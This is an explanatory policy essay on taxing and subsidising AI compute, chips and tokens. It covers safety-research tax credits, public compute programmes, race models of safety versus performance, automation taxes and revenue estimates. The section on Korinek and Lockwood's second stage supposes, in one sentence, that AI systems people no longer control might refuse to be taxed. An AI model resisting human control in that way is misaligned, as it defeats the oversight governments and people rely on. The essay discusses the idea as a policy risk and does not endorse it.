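A tax on chips is the hardest to avoid by moving abroad because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. If the United States and Taiwan taxed every chip at the point of sale, a data centre in the Gulf would pay the same tax as one in Texas. But buyers everywhere would be paying tax to those two governments, which many countries would resent. China would have another reason to build up its own chip industry, as it is already doing in response to American export controls.

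Countries could instead agree to tax together. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Lian and Schaab's 2026 manuscript *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* models how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate.

Suppose, in an example separate from their model, that a tax on research reduces a country's output by 10 and prevents 16 of harm, which two countries share equally. A country that acts alone loses 10 and gains 8, so it won't act. If both tax, each loses 10 and gains 16. But each would do even better by leaving the taxing to the other, so an agreement to tax lasts only if each can check the other's compute.

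Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a similar problem between companies, which may release AI too early when being first brings a large enough advantage. They also find that companies sometimes wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

Countries may not need a full agreement if the country that is behind would be cautious without one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, the country that is behind waits to use the technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that it is not very capable. This restraint can fail between bitter rivals, and China is a highly capable rival.

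Few of the countries most willing to cooperate have frontier developers. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, recommends that the EU build a common approach to AI with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project.) Such a group has many customers, so it could tax AI use and withstand American tariffs better than a single country could. An agreement to tax frontier research would need only a few members, but they would have to include the United States and China.

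## What can subsidies achieve?

Developers may move their computing abroad to avoid a tax, but a subsidy gives them no reason to leave. A government that can't persuade other countries to join a tax might therefore prefer to pay for safer behaviour. However, much of the money can go to companies for things they would have done anyway.

### Paying for less harm

Suppose a developer would use 100 units of research compute, and each unit does $5 of harm to other people. Suppose also that a tax of $5 per unit would lead the developer to cut back to 80 units. A subsidy of $5 for every unit below 100 would produce the same cut, because each additional unit the developer used would lose it a $5 payment. But the developer would pay $400 under the tax and receive $100 under the subsidy.

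That $500 difference affects which companies stay in business. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) explains in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that a subsidy lowers firms' average costs and so encourages production by both new and existing firms. Suppose a start-up would lose $100 using 50 units. The tax would increase its loss, so it stays out. If the government instead offers it the same payment as the older developer for each unit below 100, it collects $250 for the 50 units it doesn't use and makes a $150 profit. The start-up adds 50 units while the older developer cuts only 20, so total use rises from 100 to 130. In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn describes this result for polluting industries in the long run, even when the subsidy equals the damage from each unit.

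Companies can also inflate the baseline, the level from which officials measure the reduction. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas and by-product of making a refrigerant. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. But *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, a later working paper, concludes that real cuts that earned no credit probably came close to balancing the undeserved credits, partly because some of the rules were conservative.

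A baseline for compute would be much harder to set. A frontier developer's compute use can quadruple in a year without any policy, so officials would be paying for reductions from a level they could only estimate. EPA suggests repaying part of a firm's verified spending on reducing harm, which requires no baseline. For frontier AI, that mostly means paying part of the cost of safety research.

### A tax credit for safety research

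Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, working out what happens inside them and finding ways to keep them under human control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers do too little of it because the upfront costs are high and the results also help their competitors. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe.

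One proposal has three parts: a tax credit for safety research, a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and penalties that take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. According to a TaxProf Blog review of an earlier draft, the research credit would cover spending on areas such as alignment research (getting models to behave as intended), testing against attacks, tools for interpreting models, and staff training.

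The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit influenced where they spent the next dollar. Arbel sees the same allocation problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured and gave the team 1% to 2%.

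Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a more detailed rival version, a 25% credit that applies only to spending above the previous year's level. Companies claiming the credit would have to publish their findings and maintain a public risk management policy, and the credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Congress to include it in the 2025 budget bill. The bill that passed restored the first-year deduction but had no safety credit.

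Rewarding only increases in spending saves public money, but it gives developers little incentive to spend more. If a developer with a growing safety budget spends an extra $1 million this year, it earns $250,000. That raises next year's baseline by $1 million, which cuts next year's credit by $250,000. At 8% interest, the developer has gained less than $19,000, or about 2% of what it spent. A developer that permanently raises its spending by $1 million a year does a little better, since it earns the $250,000 once and keeps it. Congress could fix the baseline at one year's spending, but in an industry growing this fast, nearly all spending would soon count as an increase.

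The ordinary US research credit also weakens the incentive from a safety credit because it covers capability research too. *Research Credit Audits*, by Roberson, Donatello and DeSantis, puts the ordinary credit at generally 20% under the traditional method. If a company could claim just one credit for each dollar, a 25% safety credit would give safety work an advantage of only five percentage points. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to complement the existing one, so the law should let companies claim both.

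Like the first-year deduction, a credit would be worth little at first to unprofitable developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could use it at once. Even if developers could carry unused credits forward, as companies can with the orphan drug credit, a credit they couldn't use until 2030 would be a weak reason to move researchers today. To influence the specialist developers, Congress would have to pay the credit in cash.

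### What research credits have bought

Tax credits for research increase research spending. In a 2000 review, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of credit produced about a dollar of extra spending. But companies have a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as research, so reported spending can exaggerate the effect.

The orphan drug credit is the best test of the plan because the plan is modelled on it. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin 2006) compared rare diseases with others slightly too common to qualify. The Orphan Drug Act, which created the credit, increased the yearly number of new clinical trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68%. For the rarest of them, the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved.

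Companies also made common diseases count as rare by subdividing them. The law counts a disease as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it, so a company could seek approval for a small subgroup of a more common disease and then sell the drug more widely. Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials the law generated were for such subgroups. *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) attributes half of the total research response to subdivided diseases, but finds that companies would have developed only 10% of those drugs without the law. Most of the money therefore funded new research, although much of it went to diseases that Congress hadn't meant to help.

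The 200,000-patient rule replaced a more accurate one. At first, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, which was the problem Congress wanted to solve. Proving this was so difficult and expensive that companies barely responded, so in 1984 Congress switched to counting patients. Subsidizing safety research involves the same choice between an accurate definition that is hard to apply and a simple one that companies can exploit.

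China gives big tax cuts to firms whose research spending passes a threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that 24.2% of the research spending these firms reported was relabeled spending on other things. The researchers still think the policy is worthwhile if the research has even modest benefits for other firms. In Britain, the tax office estimated that error and fraud accounted for about a sixth of research tax relief in 2020–21.

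Suppose a safety credit led a developer to report $133 million of safety research instead of $100 million. If 24% of the reported sum were other spending relabelled as safety research, the real total would be about $101 million, an increase of only about $1 million.

### Can officials tell safety from capability?

Relabelling could be easier in AI than in medicine, because developers use the same researchers and chips for safety and capability research. If a developer spends 50 times as much on capability research as on safety research, it can double its reported safety spending by reclassifying 2% of its capability spending.

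Arbel calls this the most serious objection to the credit, and replies that companies would be irrational to set up elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research, especially if it hurt their reputation. But a company can collect a subsidy without such a scheme by relabeling some of its existing projects, as many Chinese firms seem to have done.

Some work is also legitimately both safety research and commercial development. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them refuse more harmful requests and also makes them better at following instructions, which customers pay for. Arbel accepts that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability even without specific safety work. The eight research areas in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation include human–AI collaboration, which could cover much ordinary product design.

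The requirement to publish discourages developers from relabelling valuable capability research to get the credit, because they would have to show that research to competitors. They therefore have a reason to claim only for work they don't mind sharing. The proposal lets companies withhold sensitive details, but this safeguard would fail if they could withhold anything commercially useful.

Governments can also pay outside researchers directly. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund in 2025 that offers grants and computing time, and experts judge each proposal before any money goes out. This takes more staff than a tax credit, but it pays for chosen projects instead of a whole category of work, and tax officials don't need to understand the research.

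A subsidy's effect also depends on who receives it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells several competing firms access to its model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of what the firms gain. A subsidy to the developer raises total safety only if the firms do no safety training of their own. If they do, they cut back as the developer does more. For instance, if the firms want 100 units of safety and the developer provides 40, they add 60. If a subsidy raises the developer's share to 60, they add 40 and the total stays at 100. When the firms do their own safety training, the government should therefore subsidise them instead of the developer.

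Tsoy also finds that subsidies and fines for accidents both increase safety, but fines reduce profits, while subsidies increase profits and cost public money. The model covers ordinary failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risk.

A subsidy for safety compute also doesn't create any chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the benefits of better models but allows more time for safety work that needs little compute. A tax credit leaves this choice to the developer. A government that wanted the compute to come from capability research could tax that research and return the money to developers for verified safety work, which would also fund the subsidy.

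### Credits for buyers and penalties for failures

Arbel illustrates the customer incentive with a tax credit of 10% per token for models that pass a safety certification. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification, much as Korean appliance makers redesigned their products to meet American energy standards.

If every Anthropic customer had qualified for a 10% credit in the first half of 2026, it would have cost about $1.6 billion. Much of that would have rewarded purchases that customers were making anyway. The 2009 American programme that paid drivers to replace old cars had a similar problem. According to EPA, most of the money went to people who would have bought a car that year regardless. A credit on nearly every sale would also make training the next frontier model more profitable, just as a tax on every sale would make it less profitable.

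The credit would have more effect if some close competitors qualified for it and others didn't. A certified model priced at $10 would cost $9 after the credit, less than an uncertified one at $9.50. The credit wouldn't win over customers who can get an open model for $5.

The government could reclaim tax credits for safety research from a company whose systems later caused a serious and preventable failure. If a developer has claimed $30 million in credits and has a 1% chance of such a failure, its expected loss is $300,000, which is tiny compared with the damage a catastrophe could do. A developer that did no safety research would have no credits to lose, so reclaiming credits on its own would penalise only companies that had claimed them.

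The earlier draft also included tax surcharges on developers that create preventable risks, whether or not they had claimed credits. The revenue would pay for independent safety research and better tests. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI safety, and that developers could move abroad to avoid the penalties.

### Public and discounted compute

Governments also subsidise compute, usually for people who can't afford it. The largest programme is nearly 20 times the size of the smallest, and one has not been designed yet.

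| Programme | Size | Price to users | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Time shared by federal agencies and companies | Free | Researchers and teachers |
| California's CalCompute | None yet; design due by January 2027 | Not set | Mainly public-interest research |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest machine | Free | Researchers with approved projects |
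| EU gigafactories (planned) | About 100,000 chips each | Commercial users would pay | Companies, start-ups and researchers |
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips in late 2025 | About 65 rupees an hour, under a dollar | Start-ups, universities and public bodies |

The American programme has a weak legal basis. Biden launched it by executive order and Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The CREATE AI Act, a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators, would make the programme permanent and provide datasets, access to AI models and places to test them as well as computing time. Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass. California's CalCompute law likewise made the work depend on funding from the legislature.

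These programmes select users mainly by who they are. The American pilot listed safe and trustworthy AI among its first research priorities, California's law names safe AI as one of CalCompute's purposes, and the British government promised priority access to its AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. None of these measures requires each user to assess the dangers of what they build. Leaving out that requirement is sensible for a student using a few chips for a week, but much less so for a company that wants to train a large model at a gigafactory.

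### Wider access or a faster race?

At their present size, the academic programmes hardly affect the frontier. Britain spent about £225 million on its largest AI machine, which is less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That is enough for academics to study existing models and check developers' claims about them, but not to compete with the developers. The European and Indian programmes also aim to help local companies build their own models, so they could add competitors.

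Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what cheaper compute does to developers in a race. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to:

(safety compute)<sup>*α*</sup> / (performance compute)<sup>*θβ*</sup>

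Here *α* measures how much compute helps safety, *β* measures how much it helps performance, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds by 2<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup>.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, which is a 20% risk. If *θ* is 2, doubling the compute lowers the odds to 2.8 to 1 and raises the risk to 26%. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to 4.8 to 1 and the risk falls to 17%. When the developers are identical, a lower compute price makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if it is smaller. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models, and it probably differs between dangers. But people who worry that control becomes harder as models improve are in effect assuming a high *θ*, which implies that making compute cheaper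 for every developer is a mistake.

Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidies for one developer. A very large subsidy makes the race safer, because the subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. This works only if the prize for winning is fixed, because a developer that also gains from having better AI sooner might keep rushing even with no rival close behind.

Modest subsidies can backfire when *θ* is high. Helping the weaker developer brings the two closer together, and both cut corners to win. Helping the stronger one does less harm, but giving no subsidy is best. These results are patterns found by solving the model at many sample values, not proofs. They still count against public compute programmes that aim to create national rivals to the leading companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno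 de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

The argument doesn't apply to users who aren't racing. A university team that finds a cheaper way to detect deception in models makes safety less expensive for every developer. A public programme can therefore widen access without adding much to the race if it limits each project's compute and turns away companies trying to build frontier models. The size of the discount matters less than these rules, because even free compute can't support a frontier training run if each project gets only a small amount.

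### Support with conditions

Governments often attach conditions to their help for data centres and chip factories, but these rarely concern dangerous AI. Virginia long required companies to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify for its main sales tax exemption for data centres. The CHIPS Act of 2022 barred chipmakers that took its grants from expanding advanced production in China for ten years, and those seeking more than $150 million had to submit a childcare plan for their workers. Senator Warner's exemption is limited to energy-efficient data centres. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit or condition their incentives because of concern about data centres' effects on society.

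In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on the condition that developers evaluate the national security implications of models they built on those sites. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

In return for support, a government can only demand as much as the support is worth to the company. The first-year deduction is worth about $290 million on $10 billion of chips. A company would probably accept outside testing and incident reports to keep it, since these should cost much less. It would give up the deduction rather than delay an important model by six months. Calero's plan has a stronger reward, because a developer at its compute cap can't buy more compute at any price without an approved safety case.

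Subsidies often go to the company that owns the chips, not the developer that rents them to train a model. A safety condition would therefore have to require the owner to write safety duties into its customer contracts, and withdraw the tax benefit if a customer broke them. Large cloud companies could manage this, though they would be policing some of their biggest customers.

Supporters of incentives also argue that nothing stricter can pass. Arbel wrote in April that Washington had little appetite for mandates. By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for compulsory evaluations of advanced AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If testing becomes compulsory, a subsidy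 that depends on testing will pay companies to obey the law. There would still be a case for subsidising research, because a developer can pass a test without discovering or publishing anything that makes other developers' models safer.

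## What would the taxes cost, and who would pay?

A subsidy's cost appears in the government's budget, but part of a tax's cost doesn't, because people change what they do to avoid paying and some of those changes waste work and resources. How much an AI tax wastes depends largely on whether it falls on finished products or on the compute and model access that businesses use to make them.

### Taxing the product or its ingredients

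Suppose a firm translates documents for households. Its staff can translate a document for $100, or the firm can buy $60 of AI access and pay staff $20 to check the result. The AI method costs $80, so the firm uses it, and competition keeps the price at $80.

A 50% tax on AI access raises the cost of the AI method to $110 per document, so the firm goes back to staff translation. Households pay $100, the government collects nothing, and each document takes $20 more in labor and other resources than necessary. Under a 25% tax on the finished translation, households also pay $100, but the firm keeps the cheaper method and the government collects $20.

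The economists Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). If a government can set whatever tax it likes on each thing households buy, it should leave sales between businesses untaxed, even if it wants to reduce inequality and can't give each person the right amount of money. With no profits to absorb it, a tax on an input must raise the prices of final goods. The government could instead tax those goods directly, without raising their prices any further, and leave firms free to use the cheapest production method.

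The proof assumes that competition leaves firms no profit and that doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Frontier AI fits neither assumption, since developers spend billions before the first sale and then charge far more than each request costs to serve. Later research on imperfect competition found cases where taxing inputs can be beneficial. But high markups already discourage businesses from using AI, which is a reason to tax their use less.

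Taxes on business sales also compound when they apply at every stage. Suppose a cloud company rents $40 of compute to a developer, who sells $100 of model access to a software firm, which sells a $150 assistant to a household. If each sale is taxed at 3% and each seller passes the tax on, the household pays $158.86, so the total tax is nearly 6%. A company that does all three steps itself makes one sale and charges $154.50. A 3% tax on every sale would favour companies like Google, which own the data centres, the models and the products.

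### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood apply the production-efficiency result to an economy where AI gradually replaces workers. In the first stage, wages shrink as a share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The most a government can raise from taxing wages then falls towards zero as a share of output, so the government should rely on taxing consumption.

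A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. In both cases, $100 of earnings or savings buys $80 of goods. Owners of AI companies pay the consumption tax when they spend their gains, but it doesn't make new investment less rewarding. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax household use of AI through ordinary sales taxes or value-added tax. They treat a tax on compute as a fallback for governments that can't tax consumption enough.

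In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce in more chips, power plants and data centres. Human consumers receive little of this output, so a consumption tax raises little, and taxing compute becomes one of the main ways to collect revenue from the wealth. The government has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave invested to grow.

In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Capital that would otherwise grow 20% a year still grows about 15% after the tax. If people care more about keeping living standards similar from year to year, the best rate rises to about 11%, because future generations will be so rich that it makes sense to take more now.

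Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that the second stage calls for such a new approach. If people still control the AI systems, governments can extend the capital taxes that most countries already have. If people have lost control, it is hard to see why the systems would let anyone tax them. The possibility of losing control is a serious problem for any plan to delay compute taxes until the second stage, since a government might by then lack the power to impose them.

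The second stage still seems far off. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, but that is only about 1% of world output, and people consume most of the rest.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice is about raising revenue. They explicitly leave out taxes meant to change behaviour or charge for harm, including the risk of human extinction. In the translation example, suppose the AI method also does $30 of harm to other people for each document. The AI method then costs society $110, compared with $100 for staff translation. The 50% tax on AI access adds $30 to the cost of using AI, and the switch to staff, which looked wasteful before, now saves society $10. A tax on the finished translation wouldn't cause the switch.

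A corrective tax should therefore fall on businesses when businesses cause the harm.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) make a case for taxing some technologies because of how they affect wages. They compare navigation software, which lets people with little local knowledge work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which replace drivers. Companies choose whichever earns them more, but governments might prefer the technology that is better for workers if they can't easily compensate the people who lose out.

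Suppose the economy can develop one of two tools. The table shows their effects in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that replaces workers | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| Tool that assists workers | +5 | +1 | +6 |
| Replacement tool, with $25 billion moved to workers at no cost | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| Replacement tool, with a quarter of the transfer lost on the way | +5 | −3.3 | +1.7 |

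If the government can redistribute money without losing any of it, it should allow the replacement tool and share the gains. If a quarter of the money is lost to administration and weaker incentives to work, the two groups together are better off with the assisting tool. A tax on the replacement tool could lead companies to choose the assisting tool instead.

The revised paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), finds that steering helps more when the social safety net is less efficient. As AI reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first grow, then shrink. They shrink because there is little use in creating better jobs when machines can do nearly all of them more cheaply. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) similarly finds that concern about inequality can justify a tax on robots, but that the best rate may fall as automation spreads.

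Tools that replace workers are hard to distinguish in practice from tools that help them. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) points out that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so automating one task often gives a worker more time for the others. A uniform token tax falls on both kinds of tool, so it discourages AI use without steering it toward either kind.

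### A tax on automation itself

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that competing firms automate more than is in their collective interest, because each ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. A task costs $100 in wages, and AI can do it for $30, so automating it saves $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task then costs the industry $35 in sales, but the firm that automated it loses only $3.50 of that.

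Suppose also that the cost of adapting AI to a task rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms could make a binding agreement, they would automate only 35% and all earn higher profits. A tax of $31.50 on each automated task, which equals the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it, gives the same result without an agreement.

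A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates. With a 30% profit tax, a firm still makes the most money by automating 66.5% of its tasks. A basic income helps displaced workers but doesn't change the firm's choice either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend the revenue from an automation tax on retraining, since the harm and the right tax both shrink as workers find new jobs faster.

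In the example, a token tax would need to be 105% to add $31.50 to a task that uses $30 of AI. A 3% token tax adds 90 cents and lowers the share of automated tasks from 66.5% to 65.6%. An automation tax would be much better targeted, but officials would have to know which tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of firms' purchases, which could give an approximate figure.

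Their basic model also covers one industry and assumes that its owners spend none of their profits there. But owners spend or invest that money somewhere, so some of the lost demand reappears in other industries. The argument is strongest if many industries automate at once and displaced workers take years to recover.

### The critics' case

Critics worry most about lost productivity. The think tank ITIF, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, notes that American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but official forecasters expect only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. It argues that a tax would slow the technology most likely to close that gap, especially at small firms. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* compares a compute tax to a cigarette tax and objects that computing is not a vice.

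The loss to society depends on the tax rate and on how far the pre-tax price exceeds cost. In a competitive market where demand has an elasticity of 1, a 3% tax costs society about 1.5 cents for every dollar it raises, and a 30% tax about 14 cents. But Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs in the first half of 2026. If it passed on a 3% tax in full, the lost sales would cost society about 67 cents for every dollar raised, or 20 cents if the elasticity were 0.3. Most of this loss would disappear while its chips were fully used, because other customers would take the capacity. Critics are therefore right that even a low tax could be an expensive way to raise money. Slower growth may be worth accepting if it prevents a greater harm, but that argument supports only taxes that reduce the harm.

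ITIF also warns that investment would go abroad, and says companies are already looking at Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. A tax on local customers would largely avoid this shift.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that no law could define the thing to be taxed. Training a language model would count, but it is less clear whether video games, laptops or a phone that corrects spelling should. A narrow definition encourages companies to relabel their computing, while a broad one covers everything with a processor. Lawmakers can avoid the worst of these problems by taxing only large users of data-centre chips. Albrecht's warning about exemptions is harder to answer, because each one gives companies something to lobby for, and sponsors of AI taxes have already suggested exempting research, medicine and open models.

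Albrecht adds that compute might deserve a subsidy, because companies that build and use more chips make them cheaper and better for everyone else. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the harms. Albrecht is wary of the approach, since people could use it to justify almost any tax or subsidy. Albrecht also accepts that a compute tax would slow automation.

ITIF doubts that governments need a replacement for taxes on wages. It calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. The share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. *AI Could Raise US Tax Take $216B By 2030, Report Says* (Pinner, 2026) reports a similarly hopeful Yale Budget Lab estimate that AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. The gain would be twice as large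 if less of the new income went to owners of capital. Past trends are a weak guide if AI becomes able to do most jobs, but for now there is little evidence that the tax base is collapsing.

The critics also think existing taxes would work better. Reason Foundation prefers taxes on consumption or profits. Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that lawmakers had solved the debt problem. They say that in the scenario where AI's gains go mostly to capital owners, taxing those gains at ordinary income rates would bring federal debt below its current share of national income. Albrecht, citing Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, would first correct the tax code's bias towards machines over workers. Korinek and Stiglitz agree that cutting taxes on labour is one of the most natural ways to steer technology.

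Both sides cite US tax history. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that industrialisation moved the United States from taxes on particular goods, which officials could easily collect at ports and distilleries, to broad taxes on income. ITEP, the think tank that counted the technology companies' tax breaks, says lawmakers waited too long to share the gains of industrialisation and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. But the reforms it praises include the personal and corporate income taxes, which apply to every industry.

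The critics have the better argument on revenue, because broad taxes raise more money, are harder to avoid and do less to distort how firms work. But a tax that treats AI like everything else doesn't discourage anyone from building it, so this neutrality is a weakness if the goal is restraint. There is some common ground on ending special breaks. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that the Republican senators Moreno and Hawley have each introduced bills targeting data-centre incentives.

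### Who ends up paying

The company that pays the tax to the government can pass the cost on by raising its prices or paying its suppliers less, or it can accept a lower profit. The table shows how the price changes when the government charges sellers $1 per million tokens.

| Market | Price rise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Many sellers who can add capacity at the same cost | $1 | Customers |
| Fixed capacity, at a price that just fills it | None | Sellers |
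| One seller, customers' valuations spread evenly | $0.50 | Shared equally |
| One seller, customers with a constant elasticity of 3 | $1.50 | Customers, and the seller also loses sales |

If a seller's capacity is fixed, raising its price to cover the tax would lose customers and leave chips idle, while saving almost nothing on costs. The seller does better to keep its price and pay the tax itself. This might not describe Anthropic, which has more demand than it can serve. A company in that position can add the tax to its bills and still sell every token, so its customers would pay.

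A tax on chips could fall partly on Nvidia. The supply of its chips is fairly fixed for a year or more, so if every country taxed them, Nvidia would probably have to accept a lower price to sell them all. Governments would collect money, but developers would get the same number of chips and research would hardly slow. If only one small country taxed chips, Nvidia could sell them elsewhere at the old price, so buyers in that country would pay nearly all the tax. A tax in the United States alone would fall somewhere in between, because American companies buy so many of the chips.

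Since no country has collected a broad token tax, the best evidence comes from other taxes. Amazon responded to France's 3% digital services tax by raising its commissions for French sellers by 3%. Google added 2% to advertisers' bills in Britain after the digital services tax there began, and later did the same in France. These surcharges suggest that large technology companies pass on much of a tax. However, Google sells its advertisements by auction, so advertisers can offset a surcharge by bidding less.

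Evidence from electricity is similar. The economists Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant found that power producers in Spain passed more than 80% of the cost of carbon permits on to wholesale prices. But cloud companies with full data centres can't immediately meet extra demand as power stations do. Customers would probably pay most of a token tax in the long run, while chip and data-centre owners would bear more of it during a shortage.

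A business that pays more for AI, such as a bank, can likewise charge its own customers more or earn less. If the tax applies only to households, a 3% rate adds 60 cents a month to a $20 subscription, whether the subscriber is rich or poor. Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes can burden poorer people more heavily and would offset this elsewhere in the tax and benefit system.

### What a 3% levy would raise

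Anthropic's sales came to about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32 billion a year at that pace. There is no equally reliable figure for the whole industry. If we guess that Anthropic makes between a quarter and half of all sales of model access and subscriptions, the industry total is $64 billion to $128 billion a year.

| What the levy covers | Yearly sales | 3% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales | $32 billion | $1.0 billion |
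| Anthropic's sales to households, if they are a fifth | $6.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| All developers' sales, on the guess above | $64–128 billion | $1.9–3.8 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the latest quarter's pace | $430 billion | $12.9 billion |

These are worldwide sales, so one country would collect only part of the money. Companies that pay the levy would report lower profits and owe less income tax, so Congress's tax estimators usually subtract more than a fifth from the revenue of this kind of tax. But AI sales are growing so fast that the figures could double within a year.

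A levy on chips would raise several times as much as one on model sales, because companies are buying chips well ahead of the revenue they expect to earn from them. Revenue from the chip levy would drop sharply if the building boom ended.

Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed charge of at most 50 cents per million tokens. HeadTopics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure* reports his estimate that it could raise up to $10 billion a year in the near term. Raising $10 billion at the maximum rate would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 55 trillion a day. China alone used more than 140 trillion a day in March, according to an official figure that *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) cites.

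A tax of 50 cents per million tokens on China's total use would raise about $26 billion a year if use did not fall. But if those tokens sold for an average of 30 cents per million, the tax would nearly triple their price and use would fall sharply. A 3% tax on the same sales would raise only about $460 million a year.

The highest estimate of revenue from a 3% levy on model sales is $3.8 billion a year, or about $11 for each American. The Yale Budget Lab thinks AI could add $216 billion through existing taxes. For the levy to raise that much, taxed AI sales would have to reach $7.2 trillion a year. Albrecht notes that Korinek told the Wall Street Journal a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". A 3% levy on tokens would also raise little at today's sales.
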